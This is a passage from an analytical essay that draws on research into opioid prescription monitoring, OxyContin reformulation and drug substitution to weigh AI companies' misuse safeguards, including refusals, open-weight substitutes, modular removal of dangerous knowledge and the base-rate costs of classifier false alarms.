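The exception is honest users with secrets to protect, who have good reasons to want no data kept. For example, a security firm's requests can describe unfixed flaws in a client's network, and the firm may have promised the client not to share those details with anyone.

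Monitoring programs faced a similar conflict. The Congressional Research Service describes disagreement over whether the databases should serve health care or law enforcement. Particular concerns are identifiable health information and patients with legitimate medical needs. The disagreement has lasted partly because the records began as a police tool and doctors became their main users later. An AI company could avoid some of this conflict by deciding at the start who may read its records and for what purpose. If it collects conversations to detect misuse, it shouldn't later use them to train models or to study a customer's business.

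When Anthropic exempts a customer from data retention, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but no one can review past requests. Victoria's multiple-prescriber alert counts a patient's prescribers over 90 days, so it couldn't work if the system deleted each prescription's record once it was filled.

If customers store the data themselves, as Anthropic plans to allow, a dishonest customer or an intruder in the customer's systems could delete or alter it. The AI company could partly address this by keeping a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. The hash doesn't reveal the record's contents, but if the company later asked to see a flagged conversation, it could use the hash to check whether the customer had handed over the original. A missing record would be a reason to suspend access.

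The company could also keep only the conversations that its classifiers flag. This would protect most confidential work and still give reviewers something to read, but it would lose patterns of requests that look harmless individually. The choice is hardest for the customers with the most powerful access. They often have the most sensitive secrets, and an intruder who took over one of their accounts could do the most damage before anyone noticed.

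## Substitution when one source is closed

Monitoring mandates reduced opioid prescribing, but people who lose a prescription may switch to another source or product, which is called substitution. Whether a control saves lives depends on how many people switch and how dangerous the replacement is. Much of the evidence comes from a change to one opioid pill in August 2010.

### The new OxyContin

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, so each pill can hold a large dose. Anyone who crushed the original pill got the whole dose at once, with a stronger high and a greater risk of overdose. In April 2010 the FDA approved a version that was hard to crush or dissolve but gave the same pain relief to patients who swallowed it as directed. The new version couldn't stop people from swallowing too many pills, and some users found ways around its design.

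Purdue Pharma's switch to reformulated OxyContin was unusually abrupt. According to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018), the company stopped shipping the old pill on August 5, 2010, and began shipping only the new one four days later, without public notice. The price stayed the same. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin, so no other company could keep supplying the old version.

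But the pill changed everywhere at once, at about the same time that Florida was acting against its pill mills and other states were tightening their rules. To separate these effects, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people toward heroin, a similar but illegal opioid, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Their basic model of the death rate in each state and year was

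deaths = state effect + year effect + δ × earlier misuse + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide shifts. For each year, δ measures how strongly a state's OxyContin misuse in 2004–2009 predicts its heroin deaths that year. It was close to zero in every year before the change, then rose through 2013.

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. But for each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, a state had 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013, or 3.6 more when the model also accounted for misuse of painkillers in general. The lower estimate implies about two more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois, compared with a national rate of about one in 2010. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold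 rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net change in overdose deaths, although their estimates for prescription opioids are imprecise.

Evans and his coauthors tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and picked the one that best fitted the data. For heroin deaths, it was September 2010, the month after the switch. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracked showed a significant downward turn in that quarter, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

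They also divided states into four groups by their oxycodone supply and heroin death rate before the change. In three of the groups, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly afterwards. In the fourth, where both drugs had been common, growth didn't slow and may even have sped up a little. Nationally, the data are consistent with one extra heroin death for each prescription opioid death prevented. The new pill may therefore have helped only where heroin was hard to find.

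A survey of people in drug treatment gives a rough idea of how many switched. Alpert and colleagues report that Cicero and Ellis (2015) asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin, or about 23% of the whole sample. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. People who misused OxyContin but never needed treatment may have responded quite differently.

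### Seven years later

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states through 2017 and found no sign that making the pill harder to abuse had saved lives in the long run by preventing new addictions. Overdose deaths and the number of people entering heroin treatment for the first time both rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the reformulation.

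Heroin deaths in the more exposed states began to rise in 2011. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly illegally made fentanyl, began to rise in 2013, followed by cocaine deaths. Cocaine deaths that did not involve a synthetic opioid barely changed, so the likely cause of the rise is that dealers mixed fentanyl into cocaine or users took the two together. Powell and Pacula think the new demand for heroin encouraged suppliers to find a cheaper and stronger product, which then spread through the rest of the illegal market. If so, the new pill contributed to the deaths of some people who had never used OxyContin.

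They estimate that the new pill had added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people by 2013, a 14% increase, and 11.6 per 100,000 by 2017, which more than doubled the rate they would have expected without the change. In a country of about 325 million people, the 2017 figure amounts to nearly 38,000 additional deaths in one year.

I'm inclined to trust the direction of this result much more than its size.

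Powell and Pacula's national figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened in a country with no OxyContin misuse. Illinois had the least misuse of any state, but it still had some, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data, which they themselves warn about. Their model also implies that overdose deaths would have declined after 2010 without the new pill, which is possible but hard to check.

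### Painkillers that people could still crush

The new design applied only to OxyContin, and other companies went on selling oxycodone that people could crush. Zhang and Guth (2021) argue in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* that earlier researchers blamed the wrong drug because they left out these generic pills. Using DEA records of individual sales, which became public after a court case, they found that OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills and about 20% of oxycodone by strength from 2006 to 2012.

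Zhang and Guth found that many people who had misused OxyContin moved to generic oxycodone. In metropolitan areas where OxyContin misuse had been high, generic sales made up for about 68% of the decline in OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in areas with a lot of generic oxycodone, but not in areas with a lot of OxyContin, and the rise wasn't statistically significant until 2012. When they left generic oxycodone out of their model, OxyContin again seemed to predict heroin deaths. They conclude that the reformulated OxyContin had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or from opioids in general.

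This is a serious but inconclusive challenge to the 80% figure. Zhang and Guth had no direct local measure of misuse, so they combined local sales with state survey answers about OxyContin and Percocet, another brand that contains oxycodone. Powell and Pacula got broadly similar results when they replaced their survey measure with sales of OxyContin itself. A turning point in September 2010 would also be a strange coincidence if the new pill had nothing to do with heroin. The new pill probably pushed some people to heroin, but how many remains in dispute.

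*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) tracked a different substitute, Opana ER, which contained a similar opioid in large slow-release doses. Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin was reformulated. By January 2012, the increase equaled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. Opana ER replaced almost all of the lost OxyContin use in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3% in Maine and Hawaii.

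Then the maker of Opana ER introduced its own harder-to-crush version in February 2012, and states with high Opana ER use saw a further shift to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that the growth in heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have been up to 33% smaller if Opana ER had not been available as a substitute. One possible explanation is that Opana ER made some users more dependent before they lost it, although without it they might have gone to heroin sooner.

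### Monitoring programs and heroin

A monitoring program closes a source less completely than a new pill does, because doctors can still prescribe the drug, but some patients still lose access. In *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021) compared states as they introduced electronic programs between 1993 and 2018, and found that doctors stopped prescribing opioids to some patients but didn't lower the doses of the rest. Most of the reduction in prescriptions came from long-term users, who were the most likely to be dependent.

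Some of these patients got prescriptions in other states, and some turned to heroin. The average effects below come from the paper and its summary, NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022).

| Outcome | Change after a program began |
|---|---|
| Patients receiving opioids | −13% |
| People who report using heroin | +8% to +9% |
| Deaths from prescription-type opioids such as oxycodone | −7% |
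| Deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids | About +14% |
| All opioid deaths | No change |
| Hospital stays due to prescription opioids | −7% |
| Hospital stays due to heroin | +8% |
| Hospital costs of opioid poisonings | +3% |

Balestra and colleagues estimate that one person started using heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids. This is their preferred figure from a range they calculated. They found no change in the share of people who sought or received addiction treatment, which might have been a better response to losing a prescription.

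Mallatt (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions*, looked at heroin crimes in 735 counties from 2004 to 2014. The monitoring programs had no significant effect on these crimes overall, but in the tenth of counties with the most oxycodone per person, heroin crimes rose by 49% to 89%. A local effect can be hard to detect in an average, because if heroin crimes were spread evenly across counties, a 60% rise in a tenth of them would raise the total by only 6%. Police records are an indirect measure of heroin use because they also depend on how actively police enforce drug laws.

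The effect on heroin deaths may depend on the type of monitoring program. Columbia Mailman School's *Study Examines State Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* describes research covering 2002 to 2016, in which heroin deaths were 22% higher by the third year after a state adopted an electronic program. Under "proactive" programs, which are more likely to report unusual prescribing and give the police broader access, heroin deaths were 6% lower by the third year. States with "cooperative" programs, which share data with other states, cover more drugs and require more frequent reports, had 19% more heroin deaths than states with weak programs.

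Silvia Martins, who led the study, suggests that alerts about unusual prescribing could help doctors identify patients who need treatment before they turn to heroin. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. States also choose their own programs, and a state with a growing heroin problem may choose a different kind from a state without one.

### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers, several of whom Powell and Pacula cite, have found that monitoring saves lives. Dowell and colleagues (2016), for example, linked mandatory checks and pain-clinic laws to lower overdose death rates. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different deaths. Suppose a state has 200 deaths a year from prescription opioids and 100 from heroin and fentanyl. If prescription opioid deaths fell by 7% and heroin and fentanyl deaths rose by 14%, each change would be 14 deaths. A researcher who counted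 only prescription opioids would conclude that the program saved 14 lives, one who counted only heroin and fentanyl would conclude that it caused 14 deaths, and one who counted both would find no effect.

The studies also differ in the policies they cover. Mallatt, like Balestra and colleagues, studied electronic programs in general, many of which doctors could ignore, while other researchers studied mandates. Even the results for mandates conflict, and Balestra and colleagues cite one paper that found mandates reduced opioid deaths among younger adults and another that found they increased heroin deaths. When a state introduces a mandate and a pain-clinic law together, it's hard to separate their effects. Closing a pill mill can also have a different effect from refusing a long-term patient, and total overdose deaths did fall in Florida.

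The estimated effect of a program on deaths, like its estimated effect on prescribing, can depend on which start date a researcher uses. Many programs also began in the same years that reformulated OxyContin was introduced and fentanyl arrived. Data ending in 2010 mostly predate both changes, while researchers using data through 2016 have to separate the effects of all three on deaths in the same states.

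Together, the studies give good reason to expect some switching to heroin, especially among dependent users in places with an established supply. They don't support a single estimate of how many deaths monitoring programs have prevented or caused.

### A simple test

The question for any control is whether the people it blocks end up causing or suffering less harm than before. Let *h*₁ be the average harm per user from the closed source, *h*₂ the harm per user from the substitute, and *s* the share of blocked users who switch. Before the control, each of these users accounts for *h*₁ of harm. Afterwards the average is *s* × *h*₂, assuming that those who don't switch stop. The control reduces harm only if

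*s* × *h*₂ < *h*₁

The formula at the start, *r*(1 − *s*), applies when the two sources are equally harmful. In general, a gatekeeper who refuses a share *r* of misusers prevents a share *r*(1 − *s* × *h*₂/*h*₁) of the harm, which is negative if *s* × *h*₂/*h*₁ is greater than 1.

Here are three examples for 1,000 blocked users. The first two use Balestra and colleagues' switching rate of one in six, and the other numbers are made up.

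| Substitute | Harm before the control | Share who switch | Harm if all 1,000 used the substitute | Harm after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 2 deaths a year | 1/6 | 8 deaths a year | 1.3 deaths a year |
| Heroin mixed with fentanyl | 2 deaths a year | 1/6 | 20 deaths a year | 3.3 deaths a year |
| A weaker AI model | 10 serious attacks a year | 9/10 | 2 serious attacks a year | 1.8 serious attacks a year |

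In the first example, the control saves lives because heroin is only four times as deadly as the pills. In the second, it causes more deaths than it prevents, even though no more people switch. When one in six people switch, the control does net harm once the substitute is more than six times as deadly as the pills. A policy can therefore pass the test when it begins and fail a few years later because somebody else has changed the substitute. Powell and Pacula's estimates for 2013 and 2017 fit this pattern, although the policy they studied may have been slightly harmful from the beginning.

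When the substitute is weaker than the original, the control reduces harm even if everyone switches. In the third example, nine out of ten misusers find another, weaker model, and the control still prevents 82% of the attacks.

The test leaves out several things. People who switch are not average users and may already have been at higher risk. A control can also prevent harm to people who would have started using the drug later, or harm people it never blocked, like the cocaine users who died from fentanyl. The test also leaves out honest users who lose something they needed.

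### Open-weight models as the substitute

Someone refused by a hosted AI model may be able to get the same model through an unofficial reseller, but otherwise the most obvious substitute is an open-weight model. Switching to one is much easier than switching from prescription opioids to heroin, because downloading a model is usually legal and doesn't require meeting a dealer, though running a large one takes expensive hardware or a rented server. It is prudent to assume that most determined misusers will switch, so the value of a refusal depends mainly on how much weaker the open-weight model is.

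To judge whether a misuser could substitute an open-weight model for a hosted one, a company needs to compare the two on the dangerous task itself. A general ranking of models isn't enough, because the best open-weight model might be nearly as good as a hosted one at finding software flaws but much worse at virology, or the reverse. The company should repeat the comparison when a new open-weight model comes out. It should also test the open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since a misuser can remove them.

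Suppose an open-weight model takes a year to catch up with a hosted model on some dangerous task, improving steadily from useless to equal. If every refused misuser switches to the open-weight model, refusals prevent all the harm at the start of the year, none at the end, and about half over the whole year. The open-weight model's usefulness may also jump suddenly. If an attack works only when the model can complete every step, a model that can complete most of them may be almost no help, and the next version may be able to complete them all.

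A delay helps more if defenders use it, as Mozilla did when it fixed flaws in Firefox with help from Mythos. An attacker who gets an equally capable open-weight model a year later can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes. A year may be enough to improve outbreak monitoring, but probably not to develop and distribute vaccines against many possible threats.

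Another drawback of refusal is that the company can no longer observe people who leave. A patient who switches to heroin disappears from the monitoring program's records, so the state's figures improve even if the patient is in more danger. Likewise, an AI company that refuses more requests may see fewer suspicious accounts and conclude that misuse is falling. Drug researchers could correct this mistake because death certificates often list the drug. There is no comparable record of which AI model an attacker used, and investigators may never find out.

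The test can include the value of observing users. Suppose a company would catch and stop 70% of the misusers it continued to serve. The harm from keeping them would be 0.3 × *h*₁, so refusing them would help only if *s* × *h*₂ were lower than that. If 80% switched to a model half as dangerous, *s* × *h*₂ would be 0.4 × *h*₁, and refusing them would cause more harm than continuing to serve them. As with delaying a ban, continuing to serve a user would still be reckless if the user's aim might be a biological weapon.

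Falling back to a weaker model can let the company keep reviewing some of these users' accounts. If the weaker model is no better at the dangerous task than the best open-weight model, a misuser gains nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Some misusers will notice the weaker answers and leave anyway.

### Taking the capability out of the model

Reformulation changed the product itself instead of the rules about who could have it. AI developers can try something similar by changing the knowledge a model contains. The simplest method is data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject before training. It is hard to trick a model into revealing the contents of text it was never trained on. But a company that wanted to offer virology knowledge only to approved researchers would have to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the largest scale.

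Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. They add small modules to the main network, one for each restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network learns only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the main network learns, and the developers occasionally switch on a random module so that the network learns to work with or without it. After training, the company can switch the virology module on for approved users and off for others. With four modules, it could offer 16 combinations. This is an early test of Wybitul's suggestion to store sensitive knowledge in separate modules.

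Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure what a model has lost. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A perfect removal would give 0 on the removed subject and at least 1 on everything else.

In a first experiment with children's stories, each module held one kind of story. The modular model scored 0.95 on the kinds it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one removed kind, stories about deadlines, the modular model scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Both scores are far above zero, presumably because a model can learn a lot about stories with deadlines from other stories. A model trained without virology papers might similarly learn some virology from general biology.

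The researchers then trained a model with 800 million parameters on ordinary text and code, plus a small amount of material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The modular model again came close to matching data filtering. It also resisted retraining better than models that had learned a subject and then gone through "unlearning," which is meant to remove it. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the gap on removed subjects grew with size, while performance on the other subjects stayed close to normal. These results are encouraging, but the largest hosted models are far bigger, and a model's ability to predict the text of virology papers is different from its ability to help someone make a weapon.

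Reformulated OxyContin is more like a model trained to refuse than a model with the dangerous knowledge removed. The new pill still contained oxycodone but was harder to misuse. A model trained to refuse likewise still has the dangerous knowledge, and some users find ways to get it. Switching off the module that holds this knowledge is more like taking the oxycodone out of the pill. It blocks legitimate uses along with harmful ones, so companies would still need to offer verified access to people who require the knowledge.

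Unlike refusals and account checks, removal can make the substitute itself less dangerous, because a developer could publish an open-weight model without its virology module. In the terms of the test, this lowers *h*₂, while better screening at a hosted service only changes who has to look for a substitute. The protection isn't permanent, because someone with the weights could retrain the model on virology. Roland and colleagues tested retraining with only about half a million tokens (short pieces of text), and they expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of the capability, even from a model trained on filtered data.

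The benefit would also depend on other developers. Generic oxycodone and Opana ER were still on the market after Purdue introduced its new pill, and people who wanted a pill they could crush bought those. If one developer removes virology from its open-weight model and another releases an equally capable model with virology included, misusers will choose the second. The switch to Opana ER suggests that developers would do better to act at about the same time, before users have settled on a substitute. But a company can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so any agreement to act together would protect only against capabilities that no released model yet has.

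## Patients and researchers who are wrongly refused

Gatekeepers refuse some people who never meant to misuse anything. A patient can lose a drug that was working, and a biologist can lose the best available help with an experiment. Gatekeepers seldom hear about these false refusals because the people they turn away tend to go elsewhere or give up. Most of what researchers know about false refusals comes from deliberately looking for them.

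### Clinics that refuse over the phone

For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues, 2019), research assistants called 194 primary care clinics in Michigan in 2018 that had already confirmed they were taking new patients. Each caller pretended to be the son or daughter of a woman who needed a doctor, and asked if it was okay that she took opioids for pain. Seventy-nine clinics (41%) said their practitioners would not take her. Another 81 offered an appointment, and 33 wanted more information.

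The 79 clinics refused without asking what she took. In the script, she took two or three oxycodone tablets a day for back pain after an old car accident, a daily dose equivalent to at most about 23 milligrams of morphine. Of the 33 clinics that asked for details, only four turned her down, while 20 left the decision about opioids to the practitioner after a first visit. Many clinics seem to have refused in response to the word "opioids" alone, as a crude keyword filter would.

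The woman's insurance made no clear difference, but the odds of accepting her were about three times as high at clinics with more than three practitioners as at clinics with only one. Lagisetty and colleagues suggest that larger clinics have more staff to deal with the rules on opioids, such as compulsory database checks. If so, some small clinics turned patients away to avoid the extra work.

The callers spoke to receptionists, who may have misunderstood what their doctors wanted, and some clinics might have agreed to treat the woman's other conditions. But real patients have to go through receptionists too. Studies elsewhere found similar reluctance. *Accepting new patients who require opioids into family practice* found that 27.9% of family doctors in Nova Scotia who were taking new patients would not take those who needed opioids. In *Examining Access to Primary Care for People With Opioid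 Use Disorder*, a randomized trial with 383 family physicians in Ontario, Spithoff, Mogic and colleagues (2022) found that 11% offered an appointment to a patient with diabetes but only 4% to one with an opioid addiction.

### When doctors cut the dose

Doctors can also withdraw a drug from someone who has taken it for years, usually by lowering the dose in steps, which is called tapering. UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) describes a study, led by Alicia Agnoli, of 113,618 patients who had taken a stable opioid dose equivalent to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day for a year. According to a summary by IASP, an international association of pain researchers, about a quarter of them later had their dose cut by 15% or more. Tapered patients had 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 without tapering.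 For mental health crises, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Faster cuts and higher starting doses carried more risk.

These figures may overstate the danger of tapering. The "overdose" category also included alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, and withdrawal is a direct effect of cutting the dose. Doctors may have tapered some patients because those patients were already doing badly.

Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing the same 19,377 patients before and after tapering. They excluded the first year after each taper began, expecting that patients would be safer once they had adjusted. Instead, overdoses in the strict sense rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per 100 person-years, and mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4. Overdoses increased among patients who were still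 taking at least half their original dose a year later, but did not change significantly among those who had stopped completely. Lowering a dose and then raising it again may itself be dangerous, or doctors may have restored the dose for the patients who were doing worst. The comparison may also overstate the increases, because patients entered the study only after a year on a steady dose, which may have been an unusually calm year for them.

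Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, which covers 199,836 patients with no sign of misuse, found a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide with tapering and no significant difference with abrupt stopping. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study in British Columbia, found no link between tapering and overdose among patients without an opioid addiction, but about 70% of the patients in that study took less than 50 milligrams a day. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found fewer overdoses when doctors began tapering within three months of a patient reaching a high long-term dose.

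The danger therefore seems greatest for people who have taken high doses for a long time. Taking a drug away from someone is a different decision from refusing to start them on it, and a doctor who regrets the original prescription can't undo it by refusing to renew it.

### A score beside the patient's name

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault, who had chronic pain from several conditions, went to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of a Narx Score, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*.

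The score comes from NarxCare, software that Bamboo Health sells to states, hospitals and pharmacies. It turns a monitoring program's records into numbers that appear on the prescriber's screen. Three Narx Scores compare a patient's use of opioids, sedatives and stimulants with that of other patients in the state. A separate Overdose Risk Score runs from 000 to 999. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* reports that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use NarxCare.

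The published evidence for these scores is thin. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Ohio and Indiana that compared Narx Scores with patients' answers to a questionnaire about drug use. It found a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. Patients in more severe pain, and those who were widowed, on leave, retired or disabled, were the most likely to get a misleadingly high score. The paper also cites a study in which 20% of the patients who met a common definition of doctor shopping had cancer, which often requires several specialists. A score that rises with the number of prescribers will tend to overstate the risk for patients with complicated illnesses.

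In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no study of whether showing doctors NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score helps or harms patients, and no public analysis of whether the score works equally well for different groups. They contrast it with STORM, a tool that the US veterans' health service uses to choose patients for a case review. STORM's developers tested it on more than 1.1 million patients, nearly all the veterans it was meant for, and researchers then ran randomized evaluations of its use. The developers also checked for disparities and found that STORM's predictions were worse for older, non-white and female veterans. NarxCare's score might have similar or larger disparities, but outsiders can't tell without a public analysis.

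Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from Bamboo Health's published description, using California prescription records and a national set of insurance claims. Bamboo Health had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning 75% of the patients its model flagged had the outcome. The rebuilt models had precisions between 0.01 and 0.32. Only about 1% of patients in the California data had the outcome, so a precision of 0.01 there would be no better than picking patients at random.

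But Bamboo Health trained its model to recognize people who had died of an overdose, while Wang and colleagues had to use other outcomes, such as starting medication for addiction. The gap doesn't prove that Bamboo Health's figure is wrong, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it does. They suggest several possible explanations, including undisclosed inputs and mistakes in how the original data were divided. Their main complaint is that independent researchers have no way to find out which explanation is right.

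Bamboo Health replies that the Overdose Risk Score only shows how closely a patient's records resemble those of people who died, and doesn't predict whether anyone will overdose. About 90% of patients score below 400, and a patient on a high but stable dose from a few prescribers should have fairly low Narx Scores. Bamboo Health says it leaves race, ethnicity, insurance and payment method out of the calculation, gives clients the inputs and their weights, and tells doctors never to refuse a drug because of a score alone.

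Some of this is reassuring, but the claim that the score doesn't predict anything is hard to accept. The score comes from a statistical model that Bamboo Health fitted to overdose deaths, and a busy doctor who sees 850 next to the words "overdose risk" will naturally take it as a forecast. McElfresh and colleagues also found that user guides recommended particular actions for particular ranges of scores, while marketing materials described the scores as only raising awareness. Leaving out race doesn't guarantee fairness, because the number of prescribers or pharmacies a person uses can depend on income, disability and where they live. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, argues that such scores worsen existing discrimination by race, sex, income and health. That worry is reasonable, but nobody has properly tested it with separate results for each group.

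Regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute. In 2023 an advocacy group, the Center for U.S. Policy, asked the FDA to treat NarxCare as a medical device and take it off the market, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). The FDA denied the petition on procedural grounds but promised to look into the matter, Inside Health Policy reported. FDA guidance from January 2026 may make regulation less likely because it no longer strictly rules out risk scores in unregulated software, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

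### The end of the buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves craving and withdrawal and reduces the risk of a fatal overdose. For two decades, US doctors needed special federal permission, known as the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction. *Buprenorphine Use for Analgesia in Palliative Care* notes that physicians had to complete eight hours of training and nurse practitioners 24. The law also limited how many patients each prescriber could treat, at first to 30 and eventually to as many as 275, according to *At a Crossroads*. Doctors needed no waiver to prescribe buprenorphine for pain or to prescribe oxycodone.

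Congress abolished the waiver at the end of 2022. The University of Michigan's *It’s easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* reports that the number of clinicians prescribing buprenorphine rose by 11,500 in a year, or about 27%, to more than 53,600. But the number of patients barely moved from its earlier level of 810,000 to 830,000 a month, although many people had expected treatment to expand. About 48,200 people started the drug in December 2023, compared with 46,500 a year before. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in prescriptions after the waiver ended.

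A similar problem had followed an earlier relaxation in 2021, when the government let clinicians with 30 or fewer patients skip the waiver training. More clinicians got waivers as a result, but *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* found that the number of patients generally didn't rise.

The waiver did harm that one year without it couldn't reverse, because it had shaped which clinics offered treatment and which doctors learned how to give it. Stigma and overworked clinics also remained. Fewer than 30% of Americans with an opioid addiction receive medication for it, according to *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers*. More active help did work in Michigan, where a program offering doctors free consultations and training spread gradually from county to county. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose soon after the program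 reached a county, but not in counties still waiting for it.

An AI company that loosens a restriction could see the same disappointing result. Biologists who have spent months working around a model's refusals may have moved to another tool or decided AI isn't useful for their work, and may not notice the rules have changed. The number of people a company has approved is therefore a poor measure of whether it has repaired the damage. A better measure is how many of them are doing the work it previously blocked.

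### A thousand false alarms for each real one

The rarity of misuse limits what an AI company can fairly do to the people its classifier flags. Suppose a company has 10 million users, of whom 10 are malicious. Its classifier flags 99% of malicious users and 0.1% of legitimate ones. It will flag about 10 malicious users and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The general formula is

*P*(malicious | flagged) = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

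where *b* is the share of all users who are malicious (the base rate), *s* is the share of malicious users the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of legitimate users it flags. In this example the answer is about 0.1%. Raising *s* to 100% would hardly change that. To make half of the flagged users malicious, the company would have to reduce *f* from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

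The example also makes the classifier look better than it would be in practice, because it counts each user once, while real classifiers check individual requests. If each request independently had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, a user who sent 1,000 requests a year would have a 63% chance of at least one. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would eventually ban most of its regular customers.

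A flag can still be a good reason to look more closely. If a review of each account's history cleared 99% of the legitimate users and kept 99% of the malicious ones flagged, about 100 legitimate users would remain alongside the 10 malicious ones. An equally accurate investigation by staff would then leave about one legitimate user. This works only if each step adds a new kind of evidence. A virologist whose questions trigger the classifier will also alarm a reviewer who reads only those questions, but a call to the virologist's university could resolve the concern in minutes.

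What a company may reasonably do after a flag depends on what it costs the people it has wrongly flagged. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, *H* the harm that an action would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of the action to a legitimate user. The action is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

With *p* at 0.1%, *H* has to be about 1,000 times *C*. A weaker answer to one question might cause an honest user a dollar's worth of annoyance, so it would be justified if it prevented more than $1,000 of expected harm from a malicious user. A ban that locks an honest user out of an account full of work might cost them $5,000, so it would have to prevent more than $5 million of expected harm.

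When the company applies the formula to a ban, it should count only the harm that the ban would prevent beyond what a milder response already prevents. Otherwise, the possible harm from a biological weapon is so far above $5 million that the formula could seem to justify banning everyone the classifier flags. If switching a user to a weaker model removes most of the danger, a ban adds little protection and does much more harm to a user flagged by mistake, so it can wait until someone has investigated.

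Enforcement against doctors has sometimes skipped that step. Bobby Mukkamala of the American Medical Association told KFF Health News that doctors had immediately lost their prescribing privileges, without due process, because of algorithms nobody had reviewed. In 2016, police raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, because of Pompy's prescribing patterns. The state suspended the doctor's license a year later, but a federal jury eventually acquitted Pompy of all charges. By contrast, the pharmacy chain that picked out 42 suspicious prescribers asked them for their reasons before acting.

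NarxCare's reported precision of 0.75 also depends on the base rate. Bamboo Health trained its model on about 5,000 people who had died of overdoses and 500,000 who had not, so roughly one person in 100 had died. If it measured precision on a similar mixture, the figure would be lower wherever deaths are rarer. The other accuracy figures that Wang and colleagues quote imply that the model flagged about 57% of the people who died and about 0.2% of those who did not. At those rates, if only one patient in 1,000 will die of an overdose, about 23% of flagged patients would be among those who die.

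### Fable 5 and nearly all of biology

Anthropic accepted a very large number of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The model's classifiers sent almost every question about biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the choice was deliberate and that the company knew it would frustrate legitimate users.

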